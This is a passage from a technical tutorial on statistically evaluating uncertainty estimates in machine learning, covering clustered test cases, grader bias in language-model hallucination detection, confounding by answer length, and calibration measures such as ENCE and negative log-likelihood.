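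Pairing helps because an unusual set of cases affects both methods similarly. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, telling 0.35 from 0.30 takes about 1,100 shared cases instead of 5,000 separate ones per method. With a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 560 shared cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends pairing when comparing language models' average scores. It states that pairing reduces variance by one third when two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the paper gives one half.

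If the methods make different predictions, the paired bootstrap still works, but the quantity to resample is the gap between each correlation and its own simulated reference.

A significant difference also applies only to the kind of cases tested. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets with three language models. When they changed the dataset but kept the model, the average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.09 to 0.13, which means about 55% of the pairs of scores kept their order. When they changed the model but kept the dataset, tau was 0.30 to 0.71. Resampling questions from one dataset can't show how much rankings vary across datasets, so a general claim about which method is best needs many datasets.

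### When cases are not independent

All these formulas treat each case as independent evidence. But neighbouring pixels often show the same object, consecutive days share a weather pattern, and molecules with the same skeleton tend to produce similar errors. A model may also answer ten questions about one document incorrectly because it misread the same sentence.

Miller measured the effect on average scores in three language-model tests. The first two group their questions by passage, and MGSM contains each question in ten languages. The last column is the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. It equals the number of questions divided by the square of the standard-error ratio.

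| Test | Questions | Groups | True standard error ÷ naive one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but far less independent evidence. Counting questions can therefore overstate the evidence, and this problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

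A correlation loses less precision than an average, because similarity within groups only matters if both the scores and the errors have it. For a test against zero with groups of $m$ cases,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_u\,\rho_e}$$

where $\rho_u$ is the correlation between the uncertainty scores of two cases in the same group, and $\rho_e$ is the same for their errors. Take 50 documents with 20 questions each, $\rho_u = 0.5$ and $\rho_e = 0.3$. The denominator is $1 + 19 \times 0.15 = 3.85$, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 260. A correlation of 0.10 would have a p-value of 0.0015 with 1,000 independent questions, but 0.11 with 260.

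Daily forecasts become less similar the further apart they are in time. Suppose the correlation between one day and the next is 0.8 for spread and 0.5 for error, and each correlation shrinks by a constant factor with every additional day. A year of forecasts then gives about as much information for testing the correlation between spread and error as 156 independent days.

These calculations assume that every group is equally redundant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not. A block bootstrap handles this without a formula:

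1. Divide the cases into groups that are roughly independent of each other, such as documents, whole images, families of similar molecules or stretches of several weeks.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
3. Compute the correlation over all the cases in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

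In the example with 50 documents, an ordinary bootstrap would give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.16, while resampling whole documents would give about −0.02 to 0.22. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups, such as repeated answers to the same question, for language-model evaluations. Intervals from resampling whole groups are still unreliable when there are only a handful of groups.

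The number of independent groups can be far smaller than the number of pairs. In *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) compare spread with squared error for 568 forecasts, each with 50 members and covering 33 days, which gives 18,744 pairs at every location. But 362 of those forecasts are halves of 181 larger ensembles, so there are only 387 different start dates. Many of these dates are a few days apart, so their forecasts share most of their weather. Rupp and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between successive days reduces the effective sample size.

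Pooling data from many places and seasons gives more cases, but the result may mostly reflect the difference between summer and winter. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* recommends making a separate estimate for each place and season, then averaging the estimates.

### Many methods and several training runs

If 46 scores were all unrelated to error, two or three would look significant at the 5% level on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/46, the next with 0.05/45 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

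Comparing 46 methods with one another means testing 1,035 pairs. *evalci* corrects for all of them, including any the user did not intend to report.

When researchers compare many uncertainty scores, the highest correlation is also likely to be too high, because scores that got lucky are more likely to be picked. If 46 scores all had a true correlation of 0.30 and each was tested on its own independent sample of 200 cases, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.44. When scores are tested on the same cases, their correlations vary together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Choosing the best score on one half of the data and reporting its correlation on the other half removes the bias.

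Average ranks have the same problems as other averages. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 uncertainty scores for language models that grade student answers, across 588 combinations of 14 models, 14 exam questions and three prompting strategies. The entropy of the sampled grades had the best average rank on AUROC, 4.71, just ahead of 4.82 for a score based on the share of the most common grade. But the rankings varied most between questions, and the study had only 14 questions, each with 60 to 150 graded answers. The gap of 0.11 in average rank is therefore weak evidence that entropy would rank first on new questions.

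Retraining a model with a different random seed changes both its errors and its uncertainty scores, and a bootstrap over test cases doesn't include this variation. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.794 for detecting made-up answers, with a bootstrap interval of 0.763 to 0.825. Over five random divisions into training and test data, the average AUROC was 0.812 and the standard deviation 0.010. The "± 0.010" in its main result is this standard deviation, not a confidence interval. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the variation is Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

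Averaging a score over several seeds removes some of its noise. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe this with reliability, the share of the variation between cases that would reappear after retraining. If one seed has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ seeds has

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

A score with a reliability of 0.5 from one seed has a reliability of 0.67 with two seeds and 0.83 with five. Noise in a score multiplies its correlation with another quantity by the square root of the score's reliability, as long as the noise is independent of that quantity.

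A textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two quantities' reliabilities. Li and Ni tried it on image classification, correlating the size of the prediction error early in training with how much the predicted probability fluctuated. With two seeds and about 500 images per class, the "corrected" correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of 100 classes, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. Their safer version corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and it uses the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of the estimates. On all 50,000 images, it raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

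Correcting a correlation for measurement noise estimates what it would be if both measurements were noise-free. Someone who uses a single trained model gets the noisy uncertainty score, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one.

### How many members stand behind each score

Uncertainty estimates also depend on sample size, because an ensemble's spread is computed from a limited number of members and a language model's entropy from a limited number of sampled answers. Rupp and colleagues use artificial forecasts to separate the effect of having too few test cases from that of having too few ensemble members. With too few cases, the slope of squared error against ensemble variance varies at random and can even be negative. Having too few members always flattens the slope, and adding more cases doesn't correct this.

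The flattening happens because sorting forecasts by estimated spread also sorts them by the sampling noise in that estimate. The group with the highest spread includes ordinary days whose ensemble members happened to scatter widely, and the errors on those days are smaller than the spread suggests. The reverse happens in the group with the lowest spread.

*Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, by Spaeth and Roberts of ECMWF, derives the slope that a perfectly reliable ensemble should have:

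$$\text{slope} = 1 - \frac{\text{average noise variance of } s^2}{\text{variance of } s^2 \text{ across forecasts}}$$

where $s^2$ is the ensemble variance. This is the same ratio as Li and Ni's reliability. For Gaussian ensembles with $\beta = 0.3$, a typical day-to-day variation in spread, the expected slope is 0.58 with 10 members, 0.88 with 50 and 0.94 with 100. The correlation with squared error shrinks by the square root of the slope, so 10 members lower its ceiling from 0.36 to 0.27.

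The noise variance can be estimated from the ensemble alone, without any observed weather. For a forecast with $m$ members, where $m_4$ is the average fourth power of the members' distances from their mean, the estimate is

$$\frac{m}{(m-2)(m-3)}\,m_4 - \frac{m^2-3}{m(m-2)(m-3)}\,s^4$$

Calculating this quantity requires at least four ensemble members. The analyst averages it over all forecasts, puts the average into the slope formula, and compares the observed slope with the formula's result instead of with 1.

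Spaeth and Roberts tested this on ECMWF forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead, with 10 members and 1,220 start dates. They first treated one member as the real weather, as Hopson and colleagues did. The resulting map of slopes had a correlation above 0.99 with the map from the formula. With real observations, the slope differed significantly over 15% of the area, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is some evidence of real faults, although neighbouring locations are not independent tests. Small ensembles also make faults harder to detect, so agreement over the other 85% doesn't prove that the forecasts there are reliable.

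The correction makes the test fair, but it doesn't make a small ensemble more useful. Spaeth and Roberts show this with forecast probabilities for the middle third of temperatures, where the same flattening occurs. With 10 members, most forecast probabilities ranged from 10% to 60%, but temperatures fell in the middle third only 27% to 34% of the time. With 100 members, the forecast range narrowed to 19% to 41%, while the range of actual frequencies widened to 23% to 36%. The comparison uses only 20 start dates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

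#### Sampled answers from language models

Studies of language models often use even fewer samples. Li and colleagues sampled five grades per answer. With four possible grades, the entropy can take only six values, so many answers are tied.

Small samples also bias entropy estimates downwards, because they miss rare answers. If a model gives two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and ten samples give 0.64 on average. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30 and ten samples give 1.77 on average. Small samples therefore underestimate entropy most for the most uncertain questions, which makes these questions harder to tell from moderately uncertain ones.

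*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reduces this bias with a method that ecologists use to estimate unseen species. If ten answers contain five different meanings, three of which appear only once, a simple version estimates the total number of meanings as $5 \times 10/(10-3) \approx 7.1$. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the paper's adjusted entropy was closer than the usual estimate to a reference based on 100 samples. However, the estimated number of meanings detected wrong answers better than the adjusted entropy did, so a more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily the best way to find errors.

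More samples don't always help. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that AUROC improved up to about 11 samples on one question set. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried 3 to 20 samples and found no consistent improvement across datasets. For GPT-5.4, entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.48 on one question set and 0.50 on another, both close to chance. If the exact value of a score is unrelated to error on those questions, more samples will make the estimate more precise but won't help it predict error.

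## When the error label or the mix of cases misleads

A large test set gives a precise correlation, but that correlation may still be a poor measure of how uncertainty relates to error. The error measurements may be inaccurate, or the test set may mix such different cases that the correlation mostly reflects the differences between them.

Bad error measurement is mainly a problem for language models. A temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer, but a correct free-text answer can take many forms, and researchers usually use a program to decide which answers are wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes that papers often don't state their criterion for a wrong answer explicitly and compare results obtained under different criteria.

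### How a program grades an answer

Some graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Others turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. A third kind, called a judge, is another language model that takes the question and both answers and outputs whether the two answers mean the same thing.

ROUGE-L is a widely used word-overlap score. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, then takes the harmonic mean of that series' share of the answer and its share of the reference. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among $L$ words, the score is

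$$\frac{2}{L+1}$$

"Paris" scores 1 against the reference "Paris", but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29. Many studies count anything below 0.5 as wrong, so every correct answer longer than three words would fail against a one-word reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in popular question sets have only one or two words. They also found that the standard code for BLEU, another overlap score, returns zero whenever either text has fewer than four words, so even a perfect one-word answer counts as wrong.

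### Random labelling errors

Suppose a grader flips each right/wrong label with probability $p$, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that a true AUROC of $A$ then becomes

$$A(1-2p)+p$$

At $p = 0.1$, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74, 0.70 falls to 0.66, and 0.50 does not change. The methods keep the same order, apart from sampling error, but the gaps between them shrink, so detecting them takes more cases.

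The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a more general version, which simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac12 + (a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers labelled right that are right, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. When errors are rare, $b$ can be low even with a good grader. If 10% of answers are wrong and the grader flips 10% of labels, half of the answers labelled wrong are right, and the AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65. If only 5% are wrong, it falls to 0.59.

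Random label flips are therefore harmless when ranking several scores on one model's answers, but not when comparing models. A more accurate model will seem worse at flagging its own errors just because it makes fewer of them. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested some models that answered about 94% of one question set correctly, which is easily high enough for this effect to matter.

### Answer length in both the label and the score

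Systematic labelling errors are worse because they can change which method ranks best. Santilli and colleagues studied the case where answer length affects both the label and the uncertainty score.

Many uncertainty scores start from the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12. The longer answer looks much less certain, although each of its tokens is just as probable. If the grader also tends to mark long answers as incorrect by mistake, the score will seem to detect errors that the model didn't make.

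For an extreme example, take 400 answers: 100 short and right, 100 long and right, 100 short and wrong, and 100 long and wrong. Length contains no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Another score has a true AUROC of 0.70 and is unrelated to length. Now suppose the grader marks every long answer as wrong:

| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.83 |
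| Score unrelated to length | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The useless score now wins by a wide margin.

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect with eight kinds of uncertainty score, seven graders, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They told the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which makes most answers longer than the reference. Changing only the grader changed both the AUROC values and how the methods ranked. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores under the word-overlap and text-similarity graders, but came last under the language-model graders.

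Four people rated each of 450 answers to test which graders to trust. The judges agreed best with the human ratings. ROUGE-L agreed much less, and its agreement depended heavily on the threshold. A variant that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer doesn't penalize length, but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers.

Length is the easiest shared cause to find, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have the same effect, since they make a model less certain and also overlap less with the reference. If the same model acts as the judge and produces the uncertainty score, both may miss the same errors, which would also inflate the AUROC.

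### Choosing a favourable grader

If the grader affects the ranking, a researcher can improve a method's apparent performance by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this with 14 uncertainty scores. They counted how often each score placed in the top three across combinations of models and question sets, first using the average over several judges, then using whichever grader and settings favoured that score most.

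| Uncertainty score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity (average token uncertainty) | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Probability of the single most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Entropy over meanings, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Token uncertainty weighted by importance | 6% | 6% |

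Some of the improvement comes by chance from picking the best of many noisy results, but the improvement ranges from zero to 38 percentage points, so a paper's choice of grader can easily decide whether its method appears to beat a rival. The averaged judges can also be wrong, and even under them answer length ranked in the top three surprisingly often.

### Averaging judges, or using exact answers

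Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges that differ in model and prompt, computing the AUROC under each, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost around $40.

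Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. If three judges each flip 10% of labels independently, the average AUROC for a score with a true value of 0.80 is still 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer before computing the AUROC would reduce the flips to 2.8% and raise the AUROC to 0.78. Neither approach corrects mistakes that all the judges share.

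Some of those mistakes come from the test questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions on which their judges disagreed most in TriviaQA, a common quiz dataset, and found obvious faults in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", evidently a corrupted "wild cat". Checking where judges disagree is therefore also an easy way to find bad questions.

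Agnimo and colleagues regraded three of their four datasets with a second judge from a different model family. The second judge marked fewer long answers as made up, but it ranked the answers' quality in nearly the same order, so the comparison of uncertainty scores hardly changed. The two judges could still share a bias.

The other remedy is to use tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automated tests, and writing tasks with checkable constraints, such as a required number of words. On the writing tasks, most judges' assessments led to quite different rankings of the uncertainty methods than the exact check did. The judges compared each text with a single reference text, although a completely different text could also satisfy the constraints. Only the largest judges, with an adapted prompt, gave rankings closer to those from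 the exact check.

### Pooling unlike cases

Even when the error labels are perfect, the mix of cases can mislead. The next table contains two artificial test sets of eight cases each. Each pair of numbers gives a case's uncertainty score, then its error.

| Test set | One group | Other group | Correlation within each group | Correlation over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard questions | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5) | 0 | 0.90 |
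| Short and long answers | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5) | (6, 1), (7, 2), (8, 3), (9, 4) | 1 | 0 |

In the set with easy and hard questions, the pooled correlation is 0.90, but the score only distinguishes the two groups. It adds no information if you already know which questions are hard. In the other set, the score ranks the errors perfectly among short answers and among long ones. But it is higher for all long answers, which have slightly smaller errors, and this offset completely cancels the correlation when the two groups are pooled.

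AUROC behaves the same way. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and the model gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Every hard question has a higher uncertainty score than every easy one, but the scores are random within each group. The AUROC is 0.50 within each group and 0.74 overall.

### Within-group and partial correlation

To compute a within-group correlation, the analyst subtracts each group's average score and average error from its members' scores and errors, then correlates the results. This gives 0 for the first set in the table and 1 for the second. The equivalent for AUROC counts only the wrong–right pairs within the same group.

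When the suspected cause is a number such as answer length, a partial correlation avoids having to form groups:

$$r_{ue\cdot z} = \frac{r_{ue}-r_{uz}\,r_{ez}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{uz}^2)(1-r_{ez}^2)}}$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty score, $e$ the error and $z$ the length, and each $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two of them. If the correlation is 0.40 between score and error, 0.60 between score and length, and 0.50 between length and error, the partial correlation between score and error, controlling for length, is only 0.14, so length accounts for most of the original 0.40.

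These coefficients have different uses. The pooled correlation is relevant to someone who will receive cases from the same mix and wants to know which are riskier. The within-group correlation is relevant to someone choosing among similar cases, such as a chemist comparing molecules from one family. The partial correlation shows whether the score helps predict error once length is known.

A low partial correlation doesn't always mean the uncertainty score is bad. A model may ramble when it doesn't know an answer, so length can be partly a symptom of uncertainty, and controlling for it then removes some of the real signal. Partial correlation also removes only the straight-line effect of length and gives one number for all lengths, which can hide large differences between short and long answers.

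Both problems arise in the human-labelled data that Agnimo and colleagues used, which contain summaries and answers written from supplied documents. An answer counts as hallucinated if the document doesn't support at least one of its passages. For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of the answers and 85% in the longest. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any of the 46 uncertainty scores for that model. But within each fifth, the AUROC of length averaged only 0.54 to 0.57 across the models.

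The definition of the label may explain much of this. If every sentence had the same 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would contain at least one unsupported sentence. A label based on the share of unsupported sentences would remove this effect, but it would be less suitable for a reader who needs a document with none.

The effect of answer length varied across uncertainty scores and models, so no single correction for length would have accounted for all the patterns. On Mistral-7B, two scores based on token probabilities stayed informative in all five length groups, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75. On both Llama-2 models, the same scores were near or below chance once length was held roughly constant. The AUROC of a score based on attention weights rose from 0.50 among Llama-2-13B's shortest answers to 0.77 among its longest.

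### Long answers with exact labels

Amit and colleagues did not need a grader, because each of their tasks has a single correct answer. A program splits each answer into parts, such as the entries of a matrix or the letters of a DNA sequence, and compares each part with the one at the same position in the solution. The six main tasks give more than 50,000 parts.

If we pool the parts of 1,000 answers of equal length and similar error rates, only about one in 1,000 pairs of a wrong and a right part comes from the same answer. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures whether the model is less certain on harder problems. When Amit and colleagues compared only parts of the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. A user deciding which entry of a matrix to recheck would get little help from most of these models.

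Amit and colleagues also compared models that reason before answering with otherwise identical models that do not. Reasoning increased the share of correct parts by 78% in relative terms but lowered the AUROC by 23%. They conclude that reasoning makes models worse at distinguishing their own errors.

A change in the mix of errors could produce the same result. In the example with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, suppose reasoning reduces the error rate on hard questions from 50% to 10%, the same as on easy ones. The pooled AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.50, although every uncertainty score is unchanged and the scores were never informative within either group. The score would no longer help users find errors, but this would be because the easily flagged errors had disappeared, not because the model had lost self-knowledge. Comparing the two kinds of model on problems with similar error rates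 would help separate these explanations.

Exact labels also depend on how the answers are compared. The program compares entries by position, so leaving one out can make every later entry count as wrong. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the answers first and found that this affected some tasks, but they kept the strict comparison because they considered it more realistic.

### Recommendations with scores below chance

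In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models rank 20 news articles, books, films or businesses for a user. A ranking counts as wrong if the item the user chose is missing from the top ten. They tested eight uncertainty scores with two 8-billion-parameter models on 4,000 rankings, 1,000 from each of four datasets. The table shows four of the scores.

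| Uncertainty score | Llama-3.1, pooled AUROC | Qwen3, pooled AUROC | Qwen3, range over the four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability assigned to items outside the top ten | 0.628 | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Disagreement among five sampled rankings | 0.533 | 0.381 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| One minus the highest item probability, after rescaling | 0.524 | 0.538 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| Entropy, averaged over different item orders | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

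On Qwen3, six of the eight scores were below 0.5, so rankings with more certain scores were wrong more often. Sampling error can't explain this, because the 95% interval for the disagreement score runs from 0.362 to 0.399.

A hidden mixture of two kinds of output probably contributed. In 49% of cases, Qwen3 returned the items in the order the prompt listed them. A model that copies the list will tend to copy it again when sampled, so it looks confident even though the copied order has nothing to do with the user's taste. Position also affected the item probabilities. When Wu and colleagues asked for only the best item, Qwen3 gave the highest probability to the first label in 82% of cases. Averaging these probabilities over different item orders raised the AUROC of the score in the table's first row by 0.190, to about 0.64.

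One could also reverse a score that is reliably below chance. Reversing the disagreement score would give 0.619 on Qwen3, but 0.467 on Llama-3.1. One therefore has to choose the direction using separate data for the same model and kind of task.

The score in the third row shows the effect of pooling datasets. Its AUROC on Qwen3 is 0.538 when the four datasets are pooled, but 0.492, 0.478 and 0.487 on three of them and 0.558 on the fourth. These four values average 0.504, so most of the score's small advantage over chance seems to come from differences between datasets.

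The label in this study is exact, but it counts only one item as correct when a user might have liked several. A random order would put that item in the top ten half the time, and Llama-3.1 did so 55% of the time on news. When success is this close to chance, there is probably little for any uncertainty score to predict, and none of the eight scores exceeded 0.53 on the news rankings.

### When a shared difficulty signal is enough

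Someone could argue that it doesn't matter where a pooled correlation comes from. If a company sends doubtful questions to its staff to catch errors, a score that only separates hard questions from easy ones can help. In the example with 1,000 questions, checking the half with the highest scores would find 250 of the 300 errors, compared with 150 for a random half. A test that held difficulty constant would make the score look worthless because it would miss this benefit.

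This reply is right as long as future cases come from the same mix. If the company later receives only hard questions, the AUROC drops to 0.50 even though the model and the score haven't changed. A score that reacts only to the group also doesn't help a user find the faulty line in one long answer. And if the company uses such a score to decide which answers to withhold, it may withhold them mainly from people who ask one kind of question.

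It is also worth testing whether a simpler score works as well. The analyst can compute the same correlation using either answer length or the past error rate of each case's group. In the example, the group error rate also reaches an AUROC of 0.74, so the company could sort questions by type instead of using an uncertainty method.

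## Correct order, wrong size: correlation and calibration

Even with accurate error labels and a fair mix of cases, a correlation doesn't show whether the stated uncertainties are the right size. Multiplying every stated standard deviation in the five-prediction example by ten leaves all three coefficients unchanged. The 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations to either side of each prediction, then grow from an average width of 11.8 to 118, even though the largest error is 6. Dividing the standard deviations by ten also leaves the coefficients unchanged, but then none of the five intervals contains its outcome.

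### Measures that respond to size

The simplest check divides each error by its stated standard deviation and averages the squares:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{E_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This measure is 1 on average when the uncertainties are correct, whatever the shape of the error distribution. It is 0.86 in the example, falls to 0.0086 when the standard deviations are ten times larger, and rises to 86 when they are ten times smaller. But opposite faults cancel, so the result is still 1 if errors are 1.25 times their proper size in one half of a test set and 0.66 times in the other.

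A binned comparison can find such faults. The analyst sorts the cases by stated uncertainty, divides them into bins, and computes two numbers for each bin $j$ of $n_j$ cases:

$$\text{RMSE}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in j} E_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMV}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in j} \sigma_i^2}$$

In each bin, the root mean squared error is the typical error and the root mean variance is the typical stated uncertainty. A plot of the error against the uncertainty should follow a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the stated uncertainties differ more between bins than the errors do. The bins depend only on the stated uncertainty, so if two families of molecules have the same stated values, and these are too high for one family and too low for the other, the faults can cancel within every bin.

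The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) condenses the plot into one number for $B$ bins:

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \frac{|\text{RMV}_j - \text{RMSE}_j|}{\text{RMV}_j}$$

The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is much larger when uncertainties are too small than when they are too large by the same factor. Uncertainties ten times too large give an ENCE of 0.9, and uncertainties ten times too small give 9. Even exactly correct uncertainties have an ENCE above zero because of chance, about 0.06 with Gaussian errors and 100 cases per bin.

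The miscalibration area uses intervals instead. For every probability $p$, the analyst finds the share $s(p)$ of outcomes inside the intervals that should contain a share $p$ of them, and computes

$$A = \int_0^1 |s(p) - p|\,dp$$

The intervals usually assume Gaussian errors, so a different error distribution can produce a positive area even if every standard deviation is right. Overestimated and underestimated uncertainties can also cancel out here. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors that were 25% too large for the lower half of the uncertainties and 20% too small for the upper half. Each half alone had an area of 0.07, but the area for the whole set was close to zero.

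The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the outcomes were under the stated Gaussian distributions:

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \frac{E_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

A lower NLL is better. The example has an NLL of 2.31, which rises to 4.18 if the standard deviations are ten times larger and to 42.6 if they are ten times smaller. Because the NLL combines the accuracy of the predictions with the ordering and size of the uncertainties, a model with random uncertainties can have a lower NLL than a less accurate model. A single value also means little because it depends on the units. Switching from metres to millimetres adds 6.9.

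### Higher correlation, worse sizes

In 2023, Rasmussen and colleagues applied these measures to two chemical tasks. The first was to predict the value a standard formula gives for logP, which describes how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water. They trained nine random forests on between 100 and 150,000 molecules, used the disagreement among each forest's trees as the uncertainty, and tested each forest on 5,000 molecules divided into 20 bins.

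All nine forests had a slope between 0.55 and 0.69, so the stated uncertainties varied too much. Seven of them still had a miscalibration area of 0.01 or less, because the low uncertainties were too low, the high ones were too high, and the two errors offset each other. Only three of those seven passed a test based on the variance of the ratios $E_i/\sigma_i$, which equals the mean squared ratio when the ratios average zero.

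The Spearman correlations were only 0.10 to 0.14, but the plots showed that the uncertainties still contained useful information. For the forest trained on the most data, the typical error was almost twice as large in the most uncertain bin as in the least uncertain bin.

Rasmussen and colleagues also trained a neural network on 150,000 molecules for the same task. They measured each test molecule's average distance to its ten nearest training molecules inside the network, and converted the distance into a variance. They did this both in the network's representation of the whole molecule and in its last layer before the prediction.

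The second task was to predict the energy needed to remove an electron from molecules that contain a transition metal. Here they compared distances inside an ordinary network with the uncertainty from an evidential network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. The table gives the results for all four scores.

| Task and score | Spearman | Simulated reference | Slope | Intercept | Miscalibration area | NLL |
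|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron removal, evidential | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Electron removal, distance | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| logP, distance between molecules | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.85 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.46 |
| logP, distance in last layer | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.20 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.50 |

On the electron-removal task, the evidential network's uncertainties have almost twice the correlation with error that the distance score has, but their sizes are much less accurate. According to the network's fitted line, a stated uncertainty of 0.5 electronvolts (eV) corresponds to a typical error of 0.49 eV, but a stated 2 eV corresponds to only 0.89 eV. This fault is obvious in the binned plot, but neither the variance of the network's ratios nor its NLL revealed it. The variance was 1.03, which passes the test, and the NLL was about what correct uncertainties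 would give.

The highest possible correlation differs between the two networks, so 0.41 against 0.22 doesn't prove that the evidential score is better even at ranking. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that the evidential score could still suit someone who wants only the most reliable predictions, since its low uncertainties are about right. The distance score is better for someone who needs a margin of error for every molecule.

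The logP comparison is cleaner because both distance scores are for the same predictions. The distance between molecules ranks the errors better than the other score, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.17, but its NLL is worse. Its slope of 1.85 shows that its uncertainties vary too little, so the high ones are too low and the low ones are too high.

Comparing a correlation with its simulated reference can detect some faults of this kind, but the result depends on the test set. In another experiment, Rasmussen and colleagues trained an evidential network on the curve $y = x^3$ plus noise, for $x$ between −4 and 4. When they tested it between −6 and 6, the Spearman correlation was 0.65, equal to its reference. Inside the training range, the correlation was only 0.05, against a reference of 0.27, because the network overstated the uncertainty near the edges. The wider test hid this fault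 because inputs inside and outside the training range were easy to tell apart.

### Repairing size by rescaling

If all the uncertainties are wrong by a similar factor, the repair is simple. The analyst computes

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{E_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

on separate calibration cases and multiplies every future $\sigma$ by $s$. The predictions, the ranking and all the correlation coefficients stay the same.

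A linear correction can fix a slope that a single factor can't. Rasmussen and colleagues propose multiplying each $\sigma$ by the slope of the binned plot and adding the intercept, both taken from validation data. For one evidential network, this brought every bin into agreement with the ideal line. For the logP distance between molecules, the more flexible formula mentioned earlier improved the NLL from −0.46 to −0.48, closing half the gap to the last-layer score.

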